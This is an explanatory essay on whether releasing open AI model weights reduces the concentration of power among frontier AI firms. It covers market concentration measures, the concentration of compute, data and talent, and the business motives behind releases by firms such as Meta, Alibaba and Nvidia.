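# Do open weights reduce the concentration of power among frontier AI firms?

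## What are open weights, and how could they reduce concentration?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only as a service. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi as open-weight models and contrasts them with Claude and GPT, which customers can use only through an online interface.

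The few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, called frontier firms, mostly keep their best models closed. In a 1 September 2026 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Supporters of open weights think that free copies of nearly-as-good models break the frontier firms' dominance. Critics answer that releasing weights doesn't redistribute computing power, data, skilled staff or access to customers, and that large companies give models away to protect their other businesses. Both sides could be partly right, because the AI industry is a stack of markets and releasing weights directly affects only one or two of them.

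### Weights, training and inference

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula. It takes in text split into tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and computes which token is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers in the formula, and they start as random values. During training, a program runs an enormous amount of text through the model, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks, and the final weights are saved in a file.

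Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The developer pays for training once per model, while whoever runs the model pays for inference on every token. Different companies can technically do the training and the inference, and the economic case for open weights depends on this division of work.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card. Most of them are in 896 blocks called experts, of which 16 work on any given token, so only about 104 billion weights take part in each step. All 2.8 trillion still have to be in memory, though. The file is roughly 1.5 terabytes, and serving it takes a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or something comparable, so only those who can buy or rent such a machine can run the model.

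Most users instead go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own or rented machines and sells the output, usually by the token. The developer can also be a host. Moonshot first offered K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps and programming interface and only later posted the weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier as of 3 December.

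Anyone who has the weights can also change them, for example by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a task, such as reading insurance claims, and it produces a derivative model. Some vendors of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they don't give customers the altered weights, so customers can't take the model elsewhere.

### Open weights and open source

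People often call open-weight models "open source", but the two differ in ways that matter for concentration. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To provide these freedoms, a developer must publish the model's parameters, the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

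The Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't require developers to release all their training data. The Initiative says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that privacy and copyright law often forbid resharing data, and that a stricter rule would exclude open-source AI from fields like medicine. Even so, few well-known models meet the definition. When volunteers tested existing systems against it, the research models Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Mozilla more recently examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the required account of the data. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along the spectrum because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data.

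Licences can also restrict how open weights are used. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model, but a company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. These terms leave a hospital or a small startup almost entirely free to use the model, but a large hosting company, the kind that might compete with Moonshot on price, needs Moonshot's permission.

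So a typical open-weight release lets users run a model without buying access from its developer. It does much less to reduce their dependence on the developer for the next model, because they get the finished model without learning how to make it. The OSI similarly complains in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that when a developer withholds data and code, its design decisions become everyone else's defaults.

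### From chips to customers

AI developers need chips, the specialised processors used for training and inference. Designing them takes years and a great deal of money, and customers build their software around one supplier's product. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, according to an estimate in the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Cloud companies buy the chips, put them in data centres and rent them out. Developers also need data and staff. Firms that already have users can collect more data from those users' activity, and exclusive deals can keep other data out of rivals' reach.

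Developers combine all this into models, which are then hosted and built into applications such as coding assistants, search tools and office software. Access to customers is an asset too. A company whose software an office already uses can add an AI assistant in an update, while a newcomer with a better assistant has to persuade each buyer separately.

Power can concentrate at any of these layers. A component is a chokepoint if most users depend on it and one or a few firms control it. Many of the largest companies work at several layers, and the OECD warns that they can favour their own products or bundle them in ways that make it hard for customers to switch.

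Changes at one layer affect its neighbours because the layers are complements, meaning that when one product gets cheaper, the other becomes more valuable. Free models, for example, increase demand for the cloud computing needed to run them. Releasing weights gives away the model layer's product and lets anyone with suitable machines host it. It is much less obvious whether a release reduces concentration at other layers, and it could plausibly increase concentration there.

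### Three kinds of power

"Concentration of power" covers at least three different worries, and open weights bear on them unequally.

Market power is the ability to hold prices above cost, or to shut out rivals, without losing customers. Free copies of a model most directly weaken the power over prices, because a host that overcharges for the model competes with every other host that has the same file.

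The developer of a closed model also has power over who may build what, though this is harder to see in prices. The developer can refuse a customer, forbid a use, retire a version that someone's product relies on, or offer its strongest model only to chosen partners. The OECD lists such selective access among the ways large incumbents could get further ahead. This power can persist even as prices fall. Open weights weaken it because nobody can recall a copy that someone else has already downloaded, but they don't always remove it, as the Kimi licence shows.

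Large, profitable firms also have power over public policy. They can pay for lobbying, and governments that rely on them for essential systems may hesitate to oppose them. Open weights could reduce this power only indirectly, if at all, by making the leading firms less wealthy or by giving more companies influence over policy, though some of the companies that lobby for openness are among the largest in the world.

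### The claim and five tests of it

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) briefly states the optimistic case. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published this open letter to American policymakers on 24 July 2026, and more than 270 organisations had signed it by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy. The signatories argue that when many organisations can adapt and run advanced models, competition increases among developers and among sellers of "cloud chips, applications, and services". ("Cloud chips" appears to be a slip for cloud computing and chips, which is how Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) renders it.) They say this competition spurs innovation, lowers costs and keeps the gains from being "concentrated in a few hands".

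That is a strong claim, because the signatories promise competition at nearly every layer and a wide sharing of the proceeds. It would be easy to show only that open weights benefit some users. The claim breaks down into five smaller ones that one can check.

The argument starts with price competition. If many hosts sell the same model, none of them can charge much more than it costs to run, so closed vendors must cut their prices or offer something clearly better. The open model becomes the buyer's outside option, meaning what a party to a negotiation gets if it walks away, so it can help even buyers who never use it. Falling prices alone are weak evidence for this argument, because better chips and software would also lower them. Stronger evidence would be closed vendors cutting prices because of open releases.

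Open weights will do little to reduce concentration if few users switch to open models, so both usage and spending matter here. They need to be measured separately because open models tend to sell for less per token, and a model can handle a large share of the world's AI traffic while earning little of the revenue.

The letter's signatories stress that startups and universities can build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". A newcomer can fine-tune another developer's weights or use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Many companies may build applications by adapting the same model, but that does not make them frontier rivals of the company that trained it.

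The signatories argue that open weights protect organisations from becoming locked into a single provider. How dependent a customer is on a supplier depends on the switching cost, which is what the customer must spend or lose to move to another. With open weights, the customer can change hosts and keep the model, which should lower that cost considerably. But customers may become dependent on another company instead, for instance the one developer whose models everybody adapts, or the maker of the chips that all the hosts use.

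The hardest test of whether open weights reduce concentration is who earns the profits. Economists call income above what a supplier needs to stay in business "rent", and it usually arises because the supplier controls something scarce. If models become free and the rent that used to go to their developers goes to a few cloud and chip companies instead, it is no more widely shared. Buyers may still be better off, but open weights would not have reduced concentration.

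### How the count changes the answer

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. As the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the index is close to zero in a market of many small, equal firms and reaches 10,000 in a monopoly. American competition agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 and highly concentrated above 1,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For example, one firm with 60% of the market adds 3,600 points, while six firms with 10% each add 600 in total.

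In an imaginary market, three closed firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of both tokens and spending. The HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A fourth company then releases an open-weight model, which soon accounts for 60% of all tokens but only 10% of spending, because it is cheap. Six independent hosts sell equal amounts of the model's tokens. The closed firms keep their sizes relative to one another.

| Measure | Shares, in % | HHI |
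|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 50, 30, 20 | 3,800 |
| Tokens, by seller | 20, 12, 8, and six hosts with 10 each | 1,208 |
| Tokens, by developer | 20, 12, 8, 60 | 4,208 |
| Spending, by developer | 45, 27, 18, 10 | 3,178 |

Whether concentration fell in the same event depends on what we measure. The market went from highly to moderately concentrated when measured by each seller's share of tokens, which is a major success for open weights. It became more concentrated when measured by each developer's share of tokens, because one company now develops the models that account for most of the use. Concentration fell modestly when measured by spending, and it is still far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

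In merger cases, the agencies must define what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* calls a "relevant market" before they can calculate shares within it. For open weights, the right definition depends on which kind of power one is worried about. A buyer concerned about price should count sellers. The developer behind that 60% cannot raise the price of a model that six hosts already have copies of, so 4,208 overstates its market power. A government worried that one company's design choices shape most of its country's AI should still count developers, and for that purpose 4,208 is about right.

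Even the most favorable figure does not settle how concentrated the sellers are, because the index treats the six hosts as independent. They are separate companies, but they may all rent from the same cloud. If all nine sellers ran their models on one company's chips, an HHI by chip supplier would be 10,000 both before and after the release.

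## What stays concentrated after the weights are released?

Chips are not the only resource that stays concentrated after a developer releases its weights. The best-known account of the others is *Open (For Business)* by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023). They examined the resources needed to build and run a large AI system and found that openness makes finished models available to more people, but little else. Their 2024 paper in *Nature*, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, adds that claims about open AI often overlook the industry's concentration and borrow ideas from open-source software that don't fit AI.

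### The case that openness is not enough

Widder and colleagues grant that openness can provide transparency, reuse and extension. Outsiders can examine an open system's code, documentation and data, use the system themselves, and build on it, for instance by fine-tuning. Open systems vary greatly in how much of this they allow. EleutherAI, a non-profit, released GPT-Neo's weights with training details, a public dataset and a standard open-source licence. Meta released Llama 2's weights under a licence it had drafted itself, with little information about the data.

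The paper argues that none of the three benefits redistributes power. Transparency reveals less about a language model than about ordinary software, because nobody can read the model's code and predict exactly how it will perform in a given setting. Learning how a model works also doesn't give anyone the chips needed to build a rival.

Reusing a model to serve the public is expensive. Widder and colleagues cite an "armchair estimate" that running ChatGPT took more computing each week than training GPT-4, the model behind it. A financial firm estimated that Microsoft would need to spend $4 billion on infrastructure to put ChatGPT into Bing. Those who extend a model by fine-tuning it start after its developer has made the large decisions about what it learns and how it behaves.

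The paper concludes that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field in AI. It also argues that open AI cannot on its own seriously challenge the concentration of power in the technology industry, and could even add to it. Its authors began the paper after noticing that many of the companies lobbying hardest to exempt open-source AI from regulation were the ones that open AI was supposed to threaten.

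### Computing power

Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These are the five largest American "hyperscalers", companies that run very large numbers of data centres, and all except Meta rent out capacity on a large scale. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology firms will make $660 billion of capital investments in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025.

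Some frontier firms rent computing capacity from these companies. The table draws mainly on Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which expresses each developer's capacity as an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips. The ranges are wide because most developers disclose little.

| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (million H100s) | 90% range | Main source of capacity |
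|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Own data centres |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts these five firms' combined share at under half of the world's working capacity. The rest probably goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers and hosts of open-weight models, among other uses. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the total. If two firms start with 20% of the world's capacity and their share grows by a third each year, they have about 40% after two and a half years and some 80% after five. This is an illustration,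 not a forecast. The price of renting a chip for an hour had already risen by about 30% in 2026 when Epoch AI wrote in May, and it thought the two firms' demand was the most likely cause. Hosts of open-weight models rent in the same market, so their costs rise when closed developers expand.

The cost of a frontier model depends heavily on what one includes. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to track the most expensive single training run so far. It cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. The highest cost therefore about doubled each year, a little slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured in a 2024 study. In that study, Epoch AI warned that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held.

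Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth of it going to the final training runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

Spending has since grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI's projected computing bill was $856 billion in a July presentation, up from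 the $600 billion it gave investors in February, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. A company that downloads an open-weight model gets the product of similar spending on a smaller scale, but none of the machines.

### Data and the people who prepare it

Data is harder to count than chips because developers say little about it. When Widder and colleagues wrote their paper, Google and OpenAI wouldn't disclose even how many tokens they had used to train PaLM 2 and GPT-4.

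Much of the raw training data is public. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes an archive of web pages and updates it monthly, and EleutherAI assembled the Pile from 22 smaller datasets. Anyone can download both, but neither is ready to use. BigScience, a research collaboration, combined 498 datasets for its open model BLOOM and had people filter out spam and other noise. The developers of Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, filtered Common Crawl, removed duplicates and added research papers and online conversations. The weights reflect this work, but nobody can recover the cleaned dataset from them. A newcomer that wants to train its own model has to repeat most of the work unless the developer also published the data.

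Two other kinds of data don't appear in public collections. One is material that developers license from its owners, sometimes under exclusive contracts. The other is the record of how people use a model. The operator of a popular assistant can see what users ask for, which answers they reject and how they correct them, and can use this to improve the next model, which then attracts more users. Open weights partly interrupt this loop. When a bank runs an open model on its own machines, the bank keeps its employees' conversations and the model's developer learns nothing from them. But the data is then split among many organizations, and it seems unlikely that any one of them holds data as useful for training a general model as the traffic of a leading assistant.

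Openness may even strengthen companies that are already strong, because a free input is most useful to those who already have the scarce resources needed to use it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, decided against simply making its language data open, reasoning that most Māori may lack the resources to benefit from open technology. It wrote a licence based on guardianship instead.

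The workers who label data have little power to begin with. Developers hire them through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Sama and Scale AI, which Widder and colleagues describe as matching paying customers with poorly paid workers on demand. Publishing the weights doesn't improve the workers' bargaining position or give a small developer the money to commission as much labelling as a large one.

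### Research staff

Highly paid researchers and engineers are one of the largest costs of building a model. In its 2024 study of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of development costs to research staff and 47–67% to hardware. Staff budgets seem to differ widely between developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff and miscellaneous costs in 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, spent $72 million on staff in the first half of that year, and its competitor MiniMax spent $48 million in nine months.

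The leading firms can also afford to outbid almost anyone for researchers. Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public firms, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When Meta wanted to catch up in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages.

Still, skills spread more easily than chips do. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rumours spread. An open-weight model gives people outside the frontier firms something substantial to study, so a release probably spreads expertise more than it spreads any other scarce input.

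### Access to users

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, as PPC Land reported. These figures show how large an audience a new assistant would have to win over, but they don't give market shares, since they cover different periods and many people presumably use both products.

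Besides the Gemini app, Google can offer its models through its search engine and Android phones, and Microsoft can do the same through Windows and Office. The OECD counts this kind of bundling, along with default settings and exclusive distribution deals, among the main risks to competition in AI applications. It notes that competition in search and social media eroded as a few companies became gatekeepers. A company that downloads open weights still needs its own way to reach users. An established software company may already have one and gain a good model cheaply, so a release can help it at least as much as a startup.

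A firm with more users can also spread the cost of its next model more widely. If a model costs $5 billion to develop, a firm with a billion users has to recover $5 per user, while a firm with ten million has to recover $500. The OECD finds such economies of scale in both training and inference. It cites Korinek and Vipra (2025), among others, on how an early lead can grow through user data, lock-in and similar effects. Open weights spare the builder of an application the $5 billion, but they don't help anyone recover the cost of developing the next model.

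### How far the argument reaches

The critics are mostly right that the inputs stay concentrated after the weights are released. But openness can still affect power, because some power in AI doesn't come from being able to build a large model and serve it to the public. For example, a hospital bargaining with a closed vendor needs an alternative to that vendor, but it doesn't need to be able to train a model itself.

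Calling openness "necessary but not sufficient" also doesn't establish how much it reduces concentration. A necessary condition may help somewhat on its own, or it may achieve nothing until all the others are met. Only evidence on prices, use and market entry can show which is true of openness, and there was very little of it in August 2023, just weeks after Llama 2 was released.

One reply to the critics is that running or adapting a model takes far less computing than developing one. If each chip in Kimi K3's eight-chip machine rents for $5 an hour (an assumed round figure), the machine costs around $350,000 a year. Denain and Wu report that Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development in the year to mid-2025. Many hospitals, ministries and mid-sized software companies could afford to rent the machine, but almost none could match Z.ai's spending.

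Widder and colleagues answer that a single machine can't serve the public and that running costs can far exceed the cost of initial training. The cost comparison may well hold for a final training run, but it holds less well for the whole research budget. In 2025 Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, and Z.ai's corresponding figures for the first half of the year were $183 million and $9 million.

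The timing of the two costs matters more than their size. A developer pays for research before the new model has any customers, and it can't get the money back if the model disappoints. A host can start with one rented machine and add others as orders come in. Far more firms can therefore enter hosting, even if its costs eventually add up to as much. But they will probably rent from the hyperscalers or from specialised cloud companies, so this reply doesn't apply to the concentration of computing power itself.

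The critique is also out of date in one respect. Its main corporate example of an open-weight developer was Meta, which is a hyperscaler. Since then, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax have all released strong open-weight models. None of them is a cloud giant. DeepSeek's low reported training costs startled investors in early 2025, and MiniMax rents all the computing it uses for research. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, which is fewer than OpenAI alone was using. If owning chips decided who can make good models, Chinese open-weight models would probably trail by much more than the 93 days that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

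This comparison may overstate the leaders' advantage. Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, although the group doubts that smuggling comes close to making up the difference. Followers may also need less computing because leaders have already found out what works. If they can skip experiments, they should devote a larger share of their research computing to final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax devoted 23% to final runs, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai devoted only 12%, and they consider three companies too few to settle the question. If followers do need less computing, open developers can stay close to the frontier without much hardware, but they still depend on richer firms to go first.

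OECD evidence from 2026 also suggests that the market for models is less settled than the markets around it. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Three years ago, two developers offered the best performance available at a given price. Now eight do, and a model typically keeps its place for only a few months. In cloud computing, by contrast, three companies held 74% of the world market in 2023.

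These counts show more entry and turnover, but they don't measure market share, and the OECD still describes the model market as highly oligopolistic. A developer can be among the eight by selling a middling model very cheaply, so the eight may not all compete at the highest level of capability. The OECD gives open-source development some of the credit for lower entry costs, pressure on incumbents' prices and reduced dependence on a few providers, but adds that open tools and common standards can tie users to a leading company's ecosystem. This assessment is more favourable than that of Widder and colleagues, but it covers only one layer of the industry, and their strongest evidence is about the other layers.

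### What critics and competition bodies want besides openness

Widder and colleagues take no position on whether openness is good in general. They warn that it could add to concentration if governments leave the power of large technology companies unchecked and let those companies shape the rules. The OECD views open models more favorably but doesn't rely on them to reduce concentration. It recommends that governments make data, computing power and skills easier to obtain, remove barriers to investment by small firms and promote interoperability, so that products from different suppliers work together.

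The OECD also wants authorities to scrutinise acquisitions and partnerships through which a company could lock in users or shut out rivals. Of its proposals, this one bears most directly on the ownership figures. Google, for example, rents computing capacity to Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini. An authority can examine whether a supplier uses such a contract to disadvantage a competitor, though antitrust enforcement can't make chips less scarce. The OECD acknowledges that the timing is difficult, because early intervention may hamper innovation, but if authorities wait, concentration may already be entrenched when they act.

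Limits on exclusive data contracts would let more developers use valuable material. A general duty to share data would also help newcomers, but Te Hiku Media's objection would apply to it.

Public computing programmes struggle to match the scale of frontier firms. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A government could spend far less and still support fine-tuning, testing and academic research on open models, where access to the weights helps most. But Widder and colleagues point out that publicly funded programmes generally rent their capacity from hyperscalers, so the public money goes to the companies whose position it is supposed to offset. They found one real exception, the Jean Zay supercomputer, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise built for the French government and BigScience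 used to train BLOOM.

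## Why would a company give away a model it paid to train, and could it stop?

Z.ai has spent heavily on models that anyone can now download, and Meta has surely spent far more on models it gave away. If companies do this because it helps them sell something else, they will stop when it no longer helps. Anyone who relies on open weights to restrain the frontier firms needs to know how likely they are to stop.

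### Making the other product cheap

The usual explanation comes from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), in which Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, asked why large public companies were paying programmers to write free software. His answer relies on complements, which are products people tend to buy together. When flights to Miami get cheaper, more people fly there and need hotel rooms, so a hotel owner wants flights to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky calls the lowest sustainable price the "commodity price", which arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods. He concludes that a clever company tries to turn its product's complements into commodities.

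Microsoft did this to the personal computer by licensing its operating system to IBM while keeping the right to license it to others. IBM had published the technical details of its machine so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards for it, and hundreds of manufacturers used those details to copy the whole computer. Competition drove down the profit from making PCs, while Microsoft could sell an operating system for nearly every one of them.

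The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a service is worth 100 to a buyer and needs both a model and a cloud to run it on. Running it costs 20, and the developer has already paid for the training, so there is 80 to share. If one company sells the model and another owns the only cloud, neither can earn anything without the other, so they have to bargain over the 80. The figures in the table are based on an even split.

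| Who sells the model | Who sells the cloud | Buyer pays | Developer gains | Clouds gain | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | One company | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Nobody, it is free | One company | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| One company | Many competitors | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody, it is free | Many competitors | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

A free model is worth an extra 40 per buyer to the owner of the only cloud. With a million buyers, the owner could spend almost 40 million on training a model, give it away and still profit. The buyers would gain nothing, and one company would collect all the rent that two used to share. Buyers benefit from the free model only if the clouds also compete. A closed developer has the opposite interest, since it earns most when clouds are cheap and its model is scarce.

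Real cloud markets are somewhere in between. Suppose competition leaves the clouds a margin of 10 per buyer, and a cloud company with 30% of the buyers releases a model. For every 10 of margin earned across the market, that company collects 3 and its rivals collect 7, although it alone paid for the training. So a cloud company has a reason to release models that are cheap to make and keep the expensive ones for its own customers.

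In *Laws of Tech*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern later collected dozens of similar cases, from credit cards to video games. In some, a company acts defensively, paying for a free version of something so that nobody else can control access to it. Gwern also writes that in AI, companies that sell advertising or hardware, such as Google, Facebook and Nvidia, release many models and datasets, while companies that sell access to models release less.

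### Companies with something else to sell

Nvidia fits the explanation best. Anyone who runs a free model needs chips, and Nvidia sells most of them, so its position is close to that of the only cloud in the table. Forlini (2026) adds in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers of Nvidia but want to depend on it less, partly by building their own chips. Users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers. Nvidia would presumably also rather sell to thousands of companies than bargain with a few large ones. This may be why it publishes much of the training data for its Nemotron models as well as the weights, since people who train their own models need more chips than people who only run them.

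Alibaba has a large cloud business, and its Qwen models give companies a reason to rent computing from it. But other clouds can host Qwen too, so Alibaba has the same problem as the company with 30% of the buyers. It has released the weights of many Qwen models but kept its top models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, without releasing the weights. This looks like a continuation of its existing policy rather than a retreat from openness.

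Google sells advertising, cloud computing and access to its closed Gemini models. Its open Gemma models are small, and some can run on a phone. They hardly compete with Gemini, and they get developers used to Google's tools. Releasing them costs Google little, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

For OpenAI, the model is the main product rather than a complement, so the explanation suggests that it should release very little, which is roughly what happened. After GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI released no open-weight language model until gpt-oss in August 2025, and two days later it launched GPT-5, which was stronger and closed. Earlier in 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, which suggests that reputation also mattered in the decision to release gpt-oss.

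OpenAI may also have had a defensive motive. Microsoft was already giving away a web browser when Netscape made its own open source. Spolsky suggests that Netscape wanted to stop Microsoft from getting a monopoly even in free browsers, because Microsoft could then have charged for web access in other ways. OpenAI could similarly have wanted developers who use free models to build on an American one, though that is a guess.

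### Meta's changes of course

Mark Zuckerberg made the business case for open models in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving Llama away cost it no revenue, whereas a closed vendor that gave its models away would undercut its own business. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want another company to have that kind of control over AI. He also expected outsiders to improve Llama and the tools around it, which would save Meta money.

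Meta's income comes from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter, according to PPC Land. Good AI features could keep people on Facebook and Instagram longer, so Meta wants good models to be cheap, just as a hotel owner wants cheap flights.

A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, citing the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and did not release the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the earlier strategy. Only selected partners could connect their own software to the model, so Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold.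 Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Its shares rose 6% that day, though investors may have been responding to the model itself rather than to the decision to keep it closed.

In July Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Zuckerberg said this was about a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for comparable models. Meta had never before charged businesses for access to a model (Quartz, 2026). The main premise of the 2024 essay no longer held, because Meta now had model revenue that a free release could undercut.

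Yet Meta went back to open releases a month later. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a family of models distilled from the closed Muse Spark that can run on a laptop. It also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In October Meta launched a newer model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. It then released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

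Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are used for any given token, and two top-end Mac desktops can run it together. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta listed seven platforms that already offered the model to developers, and said Amazon, Google and Microsoft were distributing the weights through their own AI services. The licence has "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free, though presumably others can't.

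Meta made its money from advertising throughout this period, so its interest in cheap models can't explain why it closed Muse Spark in April and opened it in October. Its position among the frontier firms may explain more. Nolan suggests Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and wanted to reassure investors.

Gwern's survey includes a similar case from the 1980s. The computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free graphics software for workstations, because it feared that its rival Sun would establish a proprietary standard. DEC explicitly aimed to "reset the competition" and move it to hardware, where DEC was strong. Making a technology free takes little from a company that is behind in it but deprives the leader of something it could have charged for. If Meta is following DEC's strategy, it will open its models when it is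 behind and close them when it thinks it has caught up.

Zuckerberg gave a different reason in *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay that came out on the same day as Muse Glimmer. He argues that superintelligence is safe only if many people and companies have it and can check one another. PPC Land observed that the essay doesn't mention advertising. However, Zuckerberg also writes that people always want the most advanced model and that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". Someone who believes both would probably give away a strong model after launching a newer one, as Meta did in October.

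The essay also has a political purpose. Zuckerberg says that American developers face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that the United States must rethink its policies on data and distillation for its open models to lead. A company that gives models away can ask for such changes more easily. Nolan likewise expects Meta to use its openness to argue for government support.

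### Where the explanation fails

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax have no advertising business like Meta's and no large cloud like Alibaba's. Spolsky warned about this position, using Sun Microsystems as his example. Sun sold hardware, but it sponsored free software and also promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any make of computer. Together these policies made both software and hardware cheap. Sun risked having nothing it could sell for more than the commodity price, and Oracle eventually bought the company.

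Stability AI is a closer precedent. It funded the development of Stable Diffusion, a family of image-generating models, and released the weights, hoping to earn money from hosting and custom fine-tuning, but few customers came. In Gwern's account, the gains went to everyone except Stability AI, including cheap hosts, hobbyists and specialised competitors, while companies such as Midjourney kept their image models closed and did well.

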